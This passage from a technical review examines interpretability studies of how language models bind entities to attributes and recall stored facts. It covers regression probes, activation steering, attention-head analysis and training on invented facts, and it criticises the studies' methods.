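In most single-token sets, each word always has the same role. In the capitals task, for example, "Alice" is always an entity and "France" is always an attribute. This probably doesn't affect which mechanism an existing language model uses, because the model learned to bind from ordinary text, where the same name can be the subject of one sentence and the object of the next. It matters much more when researchers train a new model on their set. That model could learn to answer correctly without developing binding IDs, and the researchers could then draw the wrong conclusion about how language models bind.

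Using one list for both roles avoids this. It also lets a researcher check whether a signal in an existing model marks a pair or only separates people from countries. The list has to be long enough to prevent memorisation. Short texts with two or three facts are enough to study binding by order, but studying the lexical and reflexive mechanisms requires texts with more facts and questions about the facts in the middle.

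## What happens when each entity has several relations?

When each person or box has one attribute, a model can answer by matching one ID with another. That isn't enough when a person, say Luke, has a current job, a dream job, a previous job and a job he dislikes. If all four carried the same ID, the model could link them to Luke but couldn't distinguish his dream job from the others.

One variant of Dai and colleagues' 2024 study of boxes tested a related case, in which seven objects shared three boxes. Values along the order direction were usually closer together for an object and its own box than for arbitrary pairs. But "is in" was the only relation, so the model did not have to distinguish between relations.

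Dai and colleagues (2026) propose that their two-number labels, such as [2, 2] for Brazil, correspond to addresses that the model itself assigns to attributes, with one number for the entity and one for the relation. They call this a cell-based binding representation, because three entities and four relations form a grid of twelve cells with one attribute in each.

### Reading two numbers from one activation

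Dai and colleagues look for the address with partial least squares regression (PLS). Suppose the rows of a matrix $H$ are the activations of many attributes, and the rows of $Y$ are their pairs of numbers, with the column averages subtracted from both. PLS first solves

$$\max_{\lVert w \rVert = \lVert c \rVert = 1} \operatorname{cov}(Hw,\, Yc)$$

The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and $c$ is a mix of the entity number and the relation number. PLS chooses the pair with the greatest covariance, so that moving along $w$ goes with a change in the numbers. It then removes what this direction accounts for and finds the next one. After $k$ rounds, it predicts both numbers from an activation's coordinates along the $k$ directions, which are called components.

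Principal component analysis (PCA), the main method of the 2024 study, ignores the labels, so much of the variation it finds among country names could reflect only which country is named. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) compared PCA with partial least squares (PLS) on Llama-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 numbers. Each method was used to predict the quantity the model would give for an entity's numeric property. PLS found a small set of predictive components for each of six properties, while PCA did not. As expected, PLS failed when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced the activations with random ones.

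The measure of success is $R^2$, which compares the squared prediction errors with the spread of the true numbers:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A prediction worse than that has a negative score.

In both Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Dai and colleagues got a nearly perfect fit with a few components. One component could not have been enough, because the two numbers vary independently in these texts, so a single coordinate can't give an average $R^2$ above 0.5. Dai and colleagues used two components to plot the activations and five for some of the later interventions. The fit was best around layer 15, in the middle of the network, and worse at layers 5 and 25.

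The attributes form a rough grid when plotted on the first two components, grouped by entity in one direction and by relation in the other. The grid is weaker evidence than it looks, because PLS searches for directions along which the numbers increase. If the activations fall into twelve separate groups, PLS will tend to lay them out in order even if the model doesn't order them.

Dai and colleagues also replaced the relation numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 with other increasing series, such as 1, 3, 9 and 27 or 1, 5, 30 and 100. The fit was only slightly worse, and they conclude that the model records the order of the cells rather than exact numbers. However, a regression with three or more components can usually fit four separate groups to any four values, including values in the wrong order. A series such as 1, 3, 2, 4 would have been a useful comparison, because if it fitted equally well, the original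 result would not be evidence that the model records order.

### Why the question leaves out the relation

Dai and colleagues next changed the activations to see how the answers changed. They used what they call one-shot queries, which contain one worked example. In one text, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The query is "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", and the answer is Berlin.

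Like the question about the radio, the one-shot query leaves out the relation's wording, so the model has to work out how Perm relates to Sean and then find the city that has the same relation to Jose. Without that wording, it can't rely on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and copy what came next.

This format also gives the researcher a convenient place to intervene, the token "Perm", because the question never names the relation and information about it has to come through that token. However, the format may encourage the model to use the order of the cities. If every person's cities come in the same order, the model can use Perm's position as Sean's second city to answer with Jose's second city. The results are also less informative about ordinary questions, which usually name the relation.

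### Moving an attribute around the grid

A regression can read information that the model doesn't use for a given question, as Bogdan and Lindsey found for the traits stored with a neighbouring character. Dai and colleagues therefore sampled 10,000 points across the plane of the first two components and chose 50 texts at random. For each attribute in those texts, they moved its activation towards a point and asked the question that has this attribute as its answer:

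$$h^{*} = h + \alpha W^{\top}(p - Wh)$$

Here $h$ is the attribute's activation, $W$ is the matrix that PLS learned, and $Wh$ gives the attribute's two coordinates on the plane. The difference $p - Wh$ is the move from those coordinates to the chosen point $p$. Multiplying by $W^{\top}$ turns this move into a change to the full activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of that change.

They then mapped the attribute's logit at each point. On the map for the city domain, each cell's attribute had the highest logit in its own region, and its logit fell smoothly with distance from the centre. Some other maps had gaps. Qwen's map for the relation domain, for example, had no clear region for the third person's spouse. Dai and colleagues explain these gaps by noting that the logit curves of several attributes overlap when only two dimensions are available.

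The procedure itself produces much of the pattern that seems to show the model looking up cells in the map. If the chosen point is where the attribute already was, the formula changes nothing and the model gives its usual answer. A more distant point means a larger change, which is more likely to disrupt the answer. Each attribute's logit would therefore peak near its own starting point along any directions that matter to the model, whether or not those directions hold an address. The paper's settings give $\alpha$ as −0.4, which in this formula pushes the activation away from the chosen point and would also produce a peak at the starting point.

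The sweep does show that the model is sensitive to these directions, and a comparison with random directions supports this. Dai and colleagues added a multiple of the attribute's coordinates back along the fitted directions, or wrote the same coordinates along random ones:

$$h^{*} = h + \alpha W^{\top}Wh \qquad \text{or} \qquad h^{*} = h + \alpha W_{\text{rand}}^{\top}Wh$$

Increasing $\alpha$ reduced accuracy sharply with the fitted directions and barely changed it with the random ones, but having a larger effect than random directions is an easy test to pass.

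### Steering the model to another cell

It is more informative to predict which wrong answer the model will give. In another of the texts, a table comes from Australia and has an Italian design, while a brush has a French design and comes from China. The question pairs the table with Australia and asks what goes with the brush, so the right answer is China. Dai and colleagues left the text alone and changed one activation in the question in three ways:

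- To steer the relation number, they shifted "Australia" from relation 1 to relation 2. The model should now look for the country that designed the brush and answer "France".
- To steer the entity number, they shifted "brush" towards another product's number. The model should now give the country that manufactures that other product.
- To steer the last token, they made the shift at "to", where both numbers have to come together before the model can answer.

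They made these shifts in layers 10 to 20. In all five domains and both models, the logit of the original answer fell and the logit of the expected answer rose. The same happened when the model read the facts as template sentences or as a plain table. In a table, the relation's name appears only in the header row, so the model has to use the column to connect a country with its relation.

These results are much stronger evidence than the map. The text contains eleven wrong countries, and a shift that merely damaged the activation would not be expected to favour France in particular. Still, a change in logits doesn't show how often France overtook China. Dai and colleagues also searched for the best strength between 0.4 and 1.6, so the results show the effect of a well-chosen shift.

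They propose that the model takes the relation number from the worked pair and the entity number from the entity in the question. Together the two numbers identify one cell, and the model retrieves the attribute stored there.

### Which parts of the model do this?

Dai and colleagues looked for the attention heads involved by comparing two versions of the text about Sean and Jose. In the second version, Sean comes from Perm and lives in Phoenix, while Jose was born in Berlin and lives in Austin. The question and the answer, Berlin, are the same in both versions, but Berlin's address changes from [2, 2] to [2, 1]. So if they copy a head's output at the last token from the second version into the first, any effect on the answer should come from the address.

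They did this for 300 texts per domain, one head at a time. Only a few heads had large effects, and most of these were in the middle layers. Replacing their outputs with average values reduced accuracy much more than doing the same to randomly chosen heads.

This locates some of the components but doesn't trace the circuit, the full set of steps from the text to the answer. Dai and colleagues say they don't know how the model creates the numbers or decides which entities receive one. They also leave open what happens when a word changes role, such as when a person first appears as someone's boss and later gets a boss of his own. Lee and colleagues explain in more detail how heads match order and identity, but only in lists with one relation.

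*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* traces a complete circuit in a much smaller model, a two-layer transformer with attention but no MLPs. The researchers trained the model to retrieve facts from synthetic texts, and it does so perfectly. At each fact, the first layer writes an address and, separately, the content to retrieve. The second layer compares the question's address with each fact's address and retrieves the content of the matching fact.

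The address is approximately the sum of a vector for the entity and a vector for the relation:

$$\text{address}(e, r) \approx u_e + v_r$$

This sum accounts for 99.8% of the variance in the addresses. It would also produce a regular grid, because the step from relation 1 to relation 2 is the same for every entity. When the researchers patched the address, the model gave the answer to a different fact.

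They also tried sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks activations into many features, with only a few active at a time. The model kept its perfect accuracy when run on the reconstructed activations, but no individual feature corresponded cleanly to a joint address. A researcher who looked only at the features could have missed the mechanism. The small model shows that a transformer can use such addresses, though Llama and Qwen may build theirs differently.

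### Do the numbers only restate word order?

In the basic texts, an attribute's place determines its address, so the regression could succeed using only a country's group and its place within that group. Dai and colleagues changed the texts in several ways to test this, but not all of the changes distinguish between the two explanations.

In one set of changes, they left the first person's facts alone and removed or shuffled the others. Eric is the second person in this example:

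| City | Address | Place in Eric's original facts | After removal | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland | [2, 1] | first | first | third |
| Boston | [2, 2] | second | removed | second |
| Dallas | [2, 3] | third | second | first |
| Chicago | [2, 4] | fourth | removed | fourth |

When fitted on one version of the texts and tested on another, the regression had an $R^2$ of about 0.8 across the original, reduced and shuffled sets.

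The objection still holds for the reduced texts. Dallas moves up one place but keeps relation number 3. If the third person loses the same two facts, a regression that uses only place order will be off by one for two of the eight cities. Its $R^2$ would be about 0.79 for the relation number and 0.89 averaged over both numbers, assuming it always gets the entity right. Word order alone could therefore explain the reported 0.8.

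Shuffling is a much better test. If both later people's facts come in Eric's new order, a regression that uses only a fact's position would score slightly below 0 for the relation number. Even if it predicted the entity number perfectly, its average over the two scores would be about 0.47. The reported 0.8 is far higher, so the activations must carry information about the relation that remains when the order changes. Steering also had the expected effect in the shuffled texts.

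The tests of reference distance do something similar for the entity number. For example, one text returns to the window after mentioning a glass and a keyboard, so Germany is the fourth country but belongs to the first product. Other versions give two or three facts about each product before returning to the first.

The regression again fitted well within each version, but this alone doesn't answer the objection, because all texts in a version use the same order. However, the regressions also transferred between these versions and the original texts with little loss. If a regression fitted on the original texts had relied only on a country's place among the twelve, its $R^2$ for the entity number in the window text would be 0. The entity number must therefore stay tied to the product when the text moves away from it and returns.

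The 13 patterns with missing facts gave the highest $R^2$, about 0.95, but this too comes from regressions fitted and tested on the same pattern. In the fifth pattern, for example, the fourth city always has the address [2, 3], so its place in the order is enough to predict both numbers. Fitting on one pattern and testing on another is more informative, because in the sixth pattern [2, 3] is the address of the third city, and a regression that had learned addresses from the order of the cities would get it wrong.

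Most of these transfers worked well. The main exceptions involved the three simplest patterns, in which each relation appears only once. In those patterns the relation number already identifies the entity, so a regression can fit both with one component, without learning them separately. A regression fitted on the most complex pattern still transferred to the simple ones when Dai and colleagues used it to predict only the relation number.

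### A number or a meaning?

The results on shuffled texts show that word order alone can't explain how the regression predicts the relation number, but they don't show that the model stores a number. Each relation still has a fixed number, so the regression might predict it from information in the activation at "Dallas" that marks it as a loved city.

Another test suggests that the meaning of the relations does matter. Dai and colleagues wrote job texts in which some relations mean nearly the same thing. In one, Bob works as a coach, serves as an editor and takes on the role of a guard, but dislikes being a student. They projected the activations with the matrix from the main texts and measured how similar the results were for different jobs. In these texts, the first three jobs formed one group and the fourth was separate. Other texts had two pairs of similar relations, or one relation followed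 by three similar ones, and the groups changed to match.

Order doesn't explain this, because the guard is next to both the editor and the student. Sentence boundaries don't explain it either, since Bob's second sentence begins with the guard. The result therefore counts against both the word-order objection and a simple numbering, in which relations 2 and 3 would be equally far apart whatever they meant. Dai and colleagues conclude that relations with similar meanings get similar numbers. It seems at least as natural to say the directions carry a mixture of meaning and order.

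The entity number is different because the entities are random, so it can't stand for any particular person or product. It always matches the order in which the text introduces the entities, as the theory predicts. But none of these variants repeats a control from the 2024 study by Dai and colleagues, in which objects and boxes kept their order but were unrelated. The order signal remained strong there, so part of the entity number might also appear in texts that only mention things in sequence.

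Zhou offers an alternative description in which the model numbers the facts in order, so the boot's text would have addresses from 1 to 12. A single direction for this count could predict the entity number with an $R^2$ of about 0.90, but the relation number with only about 0.10. If each place in the count had its own direction, though, a regression could recover both numbers. The shuffled texts make a pure count unlikely at the attributes, but they don't show what the model represents at the end of a question.

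Zhou's results for that position don't fit a regular grid well. On a regular grid, the effect of changing both the person and the relation would equal the sum of the effects of changing each one separately, but Zhou found that it does not. For facts such as "Alice loves Bob", Zhou could predict much of the variation from which fact the question is about and whether it asks for the lover or the loved, with a held-out $R^2$ of 0.82 for Qwen, 0.65 for Gemma and 0.70 for Llama. This is also a two-part address, but one part is the fact instead of the entity.

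Texts with only three entities are also too short to reveal some failures. *Mixing Mechanisms* found that order becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists, and a list of three has only one middle item. With 20 people, the grid's cells might overlap too much for the model to tell them apart, or the model might rely more on names.

### Transfer between domains

If the model used one set of address directions for all subjects, a regression fitted on cities should also work on jobs. Dai and colleagues tested this for every pair of their five domains. They also tried real documents and texts that contradict stereotypes about occupations, but the five domains give a more controlled comparison because they share the same structure.

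Direct transfer worked only partly. Dai and colleagues report an $R^2$ typically between 0.45 and 0.8, much lower than within a domain. A regression that got every entity number right but had no information about relations would average 0.5, so only scores above that require some transfer of the relation number. That transfer could come partly from the order of the relations, which is the same in the basic texts of every domain, and partly from meaning, since the fourth relation is a dislike in both the city and job domains.

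Dai and colleagues conclude that the directions vary between domains but that a consistent shift connects them. To apply the city regression to jobs, they first add a translation vector, the average difference between activations in the two domains:

$$\Delta^{(e,r)} = \mathbb{E}\big[h_{\text{city}}^{(e,r)} - h_{\text{job}}^{(e,r)}\big]$$

Their explanation is that an activation mixes the address with information about the domain, and that the two overlap. A regression fitted on cities therefore wrongly picks up some of the information about jobs as part of the address, and the translation vector corrects for this.

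Adding the vector improved the predictions. It worked better than random vectors or a matrix trained to convert activations from one domain to the other.

But the formula defines a separate vector for each of the twelve cells. To choose the right one, the researcher must already know the attribute's address, which the regression is supposed to predict. Adding the vector also moves the average of each job cell exactly onto the average of the matching city cell, where the regression already works, so the $R^2$ would probably rise even if the two domains represented addresses in unrelated ways.

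Dai and colleagues partly recognise this problem. They tried to predict the address from the translation vector alone, without the activation it was meant to correct. For some pairs of domains, this worked better than using the untranslated activation. If the vector were the same for every cell, it would always give the same prediction and its $R^2$ could not exceed 0. The vectors must therefore contain information about the addresses. A fairer test would estimate one vector for each pair of domains, use it for all twelve cells, and measure how much of the improvement remained.

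## What do single-token sets show about facts stored in the weights?

The binding experiments assign facts at random, such as that the boot comes from Mexico. Researchers can't do this with facts that a language model learned in training, such as that the Colosseum is in Italy. They have to find facts the model can already recall, and each of these comes with many related associations. A model links the Colosseum to Italy, but also to Rome, ruins and fighting, which makes it harder to tell what produced an answer.

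The single-token rule usually applies only to the answers. Names can be longer, and researchers read the activation at a name's last token.

### The account from 2022 and 2023

Most of this work builds on an account that Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 and Geva and colleagues extended in 2023. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) summarises both. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely, and then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, had a decisive effect. They concluded that these MLPs recall facts about the subject. Noise tends to exaggerate peaks in the middle layers, so the lookup may be more spread out than their results suggest.

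Geva and colleagues blocked attention between positions to trace how the information travels. They described three steps:

1. In subject enrichment, MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to the activation at the name's last token.
2. In relation propagation, information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt.
3. In attribute extraction, attention heads in later layers bring the requested attribute from the name to the last position.

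Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by 60%, while blocking attention to the other words in early layers reduced it by 45%.

Enrichment has to be general because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the name comes before the relation, so the activation at the name can't depend on the relation. The model has to make several attributes available at the name and select one later.

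### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai and colleagues studied this selection in Pythia-2.8B and found that each attention head involved contributes only part of the evidence. Many of the heads don't select the right attribute, which ranks first only when the model adds the contributions together.

The 106 prompts were meant to avoid facts that part of a name reveals, such as the gender of someone called Michael.

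They used direct logit attribution. The top-layer activation is a sum of the components' outputs, so a researcher can multiply each output by the matrix that produces the logits and see, apart from a rescaling step, how much it adds to each token's logit. This measures only a component's direct effect, not what it does by changing the input to later layers.

A head's output is itself a sum over the earlier positions it attends to. Chughtai and colleagues used this to split its contribution further:

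$$c_t = \sum_j \alpha_j \,(v_j \cdot u_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is what the head adds to the logit of token $t$, $\alpha_j$ is its attention from the last position to position $j$, $v_j$ is the vector it copies from there, and $u_t$ is the output matrix's vector for $t$. The terms for "The Colosseum" sum to the subject's contribution, and those for "is in the country of" sum to the relation's contribution.

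They averaged these contributions to the right answer over all prompts with the same relation. They called a head a subject head if the subject's contribution was more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the relation's contribution was more than ten times the subject's, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that the cut-off of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

| Component | What it promotes | Share of the right answer's logit |
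|---|---|---|
| subject heads | attributes of the subject, such as Italy and Rome | 18% |
| relation heads | many possible answers for the relation, such as Italy and Spain | 24% |
| mixed heads | both | 27% |
| MLPs at the last position | many possible answers for the relation | 30% |

The shares leave out several components that lower the answer's logit.

Subject heads promote much the same attributes whatever the question. When the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from, one subject head still promoted "basketball". The output of relation heads depends little on the subject. On a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the most important relation head promoted "territory", "England" and "Netherlands" more than "France". On the same prompt, the MLPs at the last position promoted Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia most strongly.

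Chughtai and colleagues use divisibility by 6 to explain why adding such evidence works. Suppose a number gets one point if it is divisible by 2 and one point if it is divisible by 3, and needs more than 1.5 points to pass. Only multiples of 6 pass, because they are the only numbers that get both points. In the same way, Rome gets support only from the subject and Spain only from the relation, while Italy gets support from both.

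### The Colosseum, worked through

Given the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", the model ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. Albania is a country with no special link to the Colosseum, and Rome is linked to it but isn't a country. If the heads had selected only this fact, neither should have ranked so high.

The contributions of two mixed heads show how the addition works:

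| Head | Token | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 23, head 22 | Italy | 0.960 | 0.304 | 1.257 |
| layer 23, head 22 | Rome | 0.722 | 0.220 | 0.938 |
| layer 26, head 8 | Italy | 0.963 | 0.109 | 1.072 |
| layer 26, head 8 | Rome | 1.110 | 0.095 | 1.206 |

The head in layer 26 favours Rome, the wrong answer. But together the two heads add 2.33 to Italy's logit and 2.14 to Rome's, so Italy leads by only 0.19. Components that promote countries in general can then increase the lead.

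The words "is in the country of" can favour Italy over other countries because they come after the name, so their activations can already contain information about the Colosseum. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the earlier relation words from attending to the subject, Italy fell from first to 16th among the tokens that the layer 23 head promoted from the relation. The same test made almost no difference to this head for the Eiffel Tower and the Taj Mahal. The split by position therefore shows where a head reads from, but the information may have come from another position.

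This is a bigger problem in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, one head attended only to the relation but still promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. It no longer promoted the right sport once the researchers cut the relation's access to the name. The head is a relation head by the definition above, even though its output is specific to the subject.

Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution and measured the increase in the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answer less probability. For questions about a landmark's country, the loss rose by 710% without the relation heads and 250% without the subject heads. For questions about the main nutrient in a food, it rose by 11% without the relation heads and 191% without the subject heads. How much each group matters therefore varies a lot between relations, which the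 overall shares in the table don't show.

The relation heads and MLPs promote both Italy and Spain, so a logit difference between the two countries would cancel most of what these components contribute. Comparing Italy's logit with Rome's would reveal that contribution.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

Chughtai and colleagues explain what happens once the model has looked up a subject's attributes. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to explain the lookup itself in the same model. They used one relation, the sport an athlete plays, and 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt began with a worked example about golf, so the example didn't favour any of the three sports.

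"Fact Finding" studies how models recall an athlete's sport, a task chosen deliberately because the names have several tokens. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" is usually enough to identify a sport, so the model has to combine the two before it can recall the answer. A dataset of single-token names would leave out this step.

They started with several thousand athletes and kept only those whose sport the model predicted with a probability above 50%. This threshold removes many lucky guesses, but a model can also assign a high probability to the right sport for a bad reason.

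One attention head in layer 16 did much of the extraction. Combining its weights with the output vectors for the three sports produced a probe that identified the sport of 98% of the athletes from the last token of the name. The probe wasn't trained on athletes, so it couldn't have memorised their sports. It was already about 90% accurate at layer 6, and nearly as accurate when the model was given only the athlete's name. Both results support the idea that the model looks up attributes as it processes a name, before it reaches the question.

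The researchers could then narrow the lookup to five MLP layers, which follow two layers that gather the parts of the name at its last token. The five MLP layers convert those parts into an activation that reveals the sport. When the researchers removed attention from the later layers and used the probe to read the result, this reduced network was still 85% accurate. Adding more MLP layers raised accuracy to 94%.

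They could not explain how those five layers, with about 50,000 neurons, perform the lookup. In a later post, Google DeepMind argues that there may be no simple explanation. Interpretability researchers usually try to break a computation into steps that each detect something meaningful. An image model, for example, may detect edges before it recognises an object. But if the sport an athlete plays is an arbitrary fact, no general property of the name determines the answer. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the only way to describe it fully would be to list its output for every athlete.

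This argument applies fully only to facts a model has to memorise one by one. Sports don't quite fit, because a probe given only the last token of a name could predict the sport better than an uninformed guess, and the name's cultural origin may offer further clues. For what must still be memorised, the argument gives a reason to expect such attempts to fail, but it doesn't prove that this network has no simpler structure. The team considered other explanations, such as thousands of neurons each making a weak guess, but found it hard to turn them into hypotheses an experiment could rule out.

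### Can one attribute be changed alone?

If a model stores a city's country, language and continent separately, a researcher should be able to change one without changing the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Llama2-7B. Its dataset has five types of entity, including 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

Suppose the model reads "Paris is in the continent of". The researchers replace part of the activation at the city's last token with the same part from a text about Tokyo. If that part carries the continent, the answer should change to "Asia". The same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should still give "French". They average the two success rates:

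$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Cause is how often the target attribute changes as intended, and Iso, short for isolation, is how often the other attributes stay the same.

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding the right part of the activation. The best method, trained on both goals at once, scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new prompt templates. Replacing the whole activation scored about 40%. A method that changed nothing would score about 50%, with an Iso of nearly 100% and a Cause of nearly zero, so these scores are weaker than they look. A sparse autoencoder, which learns its features without attribute labels, scored 48.6% on new entities, no better than changing nothing.

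Some attributes were easier to separate than others. The best method could change a city's language without changing its continent, but country and language tended to change together, as did latitude and longitude. The same pairs were hard to separate with all five methods that used labelled examples, so the difficulty probably comes from the model. Separation also improved in deeper layers. For a city's country, the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

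The experiment can't show why country and language are hard to separate. The model may store them together, or it may store the country and infer the language from it, in which case changing the country should change the language too. The model has learned the link between country and language for real cities, but a researcher could remove that link in an invented world by assigning countries and languages to cities at random.

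### Reading heads from their weights

All of these methods run the model on prompts. Elhelo and Geva inspected the weights directly, and for this they needed single-token words. They represent a head as a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

$E$ contains the input token vectors, $W_{VO}$ transforms the vectors the head attends to, and $U$ is the output matrix. In the product $E W_{VO} U$, the entry in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris" estimates how strongly the head would promote "Paris" if it attended to "France". Each row corresponds to one token, so a country whose name takes three tokens has no row of its own.

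A head counted as implementing a relation if the right word's score was among the highest in its row for at least 15% of the relation's pairs. The test covered 20 relations, including country to capital, verb to past tense and English to French, in six models.

To check that these heads matter, they removed up to 150 of the highest-scoring ones from Pythia-12B:

| Relation | Accuracy before | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads |
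|---|---|---|---|
| country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Removing the capital-city heads did not lower accuracy on other tasks, which averaged 0.89 before and 0.90 after. This is much stronger evidence than the random control, because it shows that the model lost a specific ability but otherwise worked normally.

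The results suggest that heads can hold part of a fact as well as extract what MLPs store. The table $M$ uses a token's input vector, before any MLP has enriched it. If a head links France to Paris in this table, part of the link must be in the head's own weights and the token vectors. MLP enrichment may also contribute, since a head can amplify an attribute that the MLPs have supplied too, so a fact need not have a single location. Elhelo and Geva also found that many heads implement the same relation to different degrees, which is consistent with several components each contributing part of a fact.

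The scores also predicted the heads' outputs for multi-token names. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the correlation was about as strong as for single-token names, or stronger.

### Recall, cues and guesses

A correct answer, which has counted as recall so far, can also be a guess based on the name. A model may say that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because it learned where she was born or because her name sounds Swedish. Chughtai and colleagues' set includes a relation for where someone is a professor, and its subjects include Charles Darwin, who never was one. Any university the model names for him must come from a looser association.

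Saynova and colleagues found this problem among the 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues used for the original account. GPT-2 XL had answered all of them correctly, but 510 contained cues that could have led to the right answer, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the facts.

They developed a procedure called PRISM to separate four cases, and built sets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models:

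- In exact recall, the model gives the right answer consistently, the subject is well known, and no filter detects a cue. For GPT-2 XL, 191 facts produced 1,322 examples.
- In heuristic recall, the model gives a consistent answer about a person who doesn't exist. It can't have memorised the fact, so it must be relying on a cue such as the name's origin or a habit of completing "was born in" with "London".
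- In guesswork, the answer is of the right type, such as a city, but changes when the researchers reword the question.
- In generic language modelling, the text doesn't call for a fact at all. These examples are openings of Wikipedia sentences.

An answer counted as consistent if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings.

Saynova and colleagues then repeated the two earlier methods on each case. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

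| Case | Where restoring MLP outputs mattered most | Fall in probability without attention to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| exact recall | middle layers, last token of the name | 80% |
| heuristic recall | no clear location | little or none |
| guesswork | late layers, last position | 40% |
| generic language modelling | late layers, last position | 7% |

The original account describes exact recall well, but not heuristics or guesses. In exact recall, the subject mattered even more than Geva and colleagues had found. When Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesses in roughly equal parts, the average again peaked in the middle layers at the name, even though two-thirds of the examples showed no such peak. An average over correct answers can therefore seem to describe all of them when it mostly reflects one kind.

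The heuristic set includes both guesses based on the name, which require the model to read it, and answers triggered by the prompt's wording alone. These wording-based answers may dominate the average, which would explain the otherwise puzzling result for heuristics.

The guesswork results fit Chughtai and colleagues' finding that the MLPs at the last position promote many countries or sports, largely regardless of the subject. If the subject contributes little, the model's answer might come from this general promotion alone and would depend on small differences in wording. Recall and guesswork could then use many of the same components, with recall adding strong evidence from the name.

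PRISM's exact-recall examples are real and famous, while its heuristic examples use made-up names, so some of the differences may come from how familiar the names are. Saynova and colleagues also report that their results depend on how probable the answer was, and that their filters miss some cues. Still, the four cases do look different inside the model. A small classifier identified the case from the restoration results 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, when chance was 25%.

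A researcher with a single-token set can apply most of these checks with little effort. Rewording each question reveals guesses that change with the phrasing, and asking the same question about an invented person from the same culture reveals answers the model can give from the name or the wording alone.

### Other models and earlier stages of training

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* repeated the original tests on 17 models and found evidence that Qwen models rely more on attention. When the researchers restored activations after adding noise, early MLPs had the largest effects in most GPT and LLaMA models, as expected. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models based on them, early attention layers also had large effects.

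The models might differ because Qwen needs early attention to combine names that span several tokens. The researchers tested this with 100 prompts whose subjects are a single token, and the difference remained. They also found a larger effect than before at the word after the subject, perhaps because a single token leaves the model less room to gather facts.

Their other tests are harder to reconcile with storage in attention. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, disrupting the attention layer where the effects were most concentrated reduced the restoration effect by only 8%, while disrupting an MLP layer reduced it by 84%. They argue that information can bypass a blocked attention layer, and they point to a test that switches off five layers at a time. In that test, blocking early attention in Qwen left far fewer subject-related words among the model's top 50 predictions.

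That last test doesn't show where the facts are stored. In the athlete study, early attention gathered the parts of a name before any lookup, so switching it off would ruin the lookup even if the MLPs held every fact. The single-token check would help, but the researchers report it only for the restoration test. Models within a family can also differ. LLaMA-3.2-3B behaved more like Qwen when the researchers switched off early attention. Early attention probably matters more in Qwen than in most GPT and LLaMA models, but the evidence doesn't show that it replaces the MLPs.

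The components involved also change during training. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (*Time Course MechInterp*, 2025) followed 160 facts, chosen by rules much like those of Chughtai and colleagues, through 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B. The model reached 80% accuracy on facts about places after 104 billion tokens of training, but needed 293 billion for facts whose answer is a person's name. They suggest this is because the model has to choose among many more prominent people than prominent places.

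Tracing which components contributed to each answer showed that 113 of the model's 1,024 attention heads were active early in training, and most of these contributed to text in general. By the end, 423 were active, including 99 specialised heads that contributed only to answers about particular facts. The set of specialised heads changed often. Only about 20% of the heads that were specialised in either the second-to-last snapshot or the final model were specialised in both.

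The MLPs looked much more stable, but the comparison is uneven because Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer's MLP as one unit. That gave them only 32 to track, and a unit with thousands of neurons will almost always seem general. The 20% figure may also reflect a slow change in the heads' roles, since more than two-thirds of the training happened between the second-to-last snapshot, at 838 billion tokens, and the final model, at 2.7 trillion. Even if the change was slow, a subject head found in a finished model may not have had that role when the model first learned the fact.

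## What is learned by training models on invented facts?

When a language model says where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may be drawing on a biography it saw in training, or it may have seen the same question and answer there. Researchers can remove this doubt by inventing facts and training a model on them. If they assign the attributes at random, the model can't infer the answer from the name or general knowledge, so it must have memorised it. Researchers also know how often the model has seen each fact, and in what words.

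Some researchers put the facts into English biographies of people with ordinary names, which usually span several tokens. Others give each subject, relation and answer a single token and surround them with filler. Researchers can use the biographies to find out what kind of training makes a fact usable, and the single-token tasks to prove results about how a network could store it.

### Why a memorised fact can be out of reach

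In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The city of work depends on the employer, and everything else is random. Each biography has one sentence per attribute, written from one of about 50 templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, and "had a professional role at Meta Platforms".

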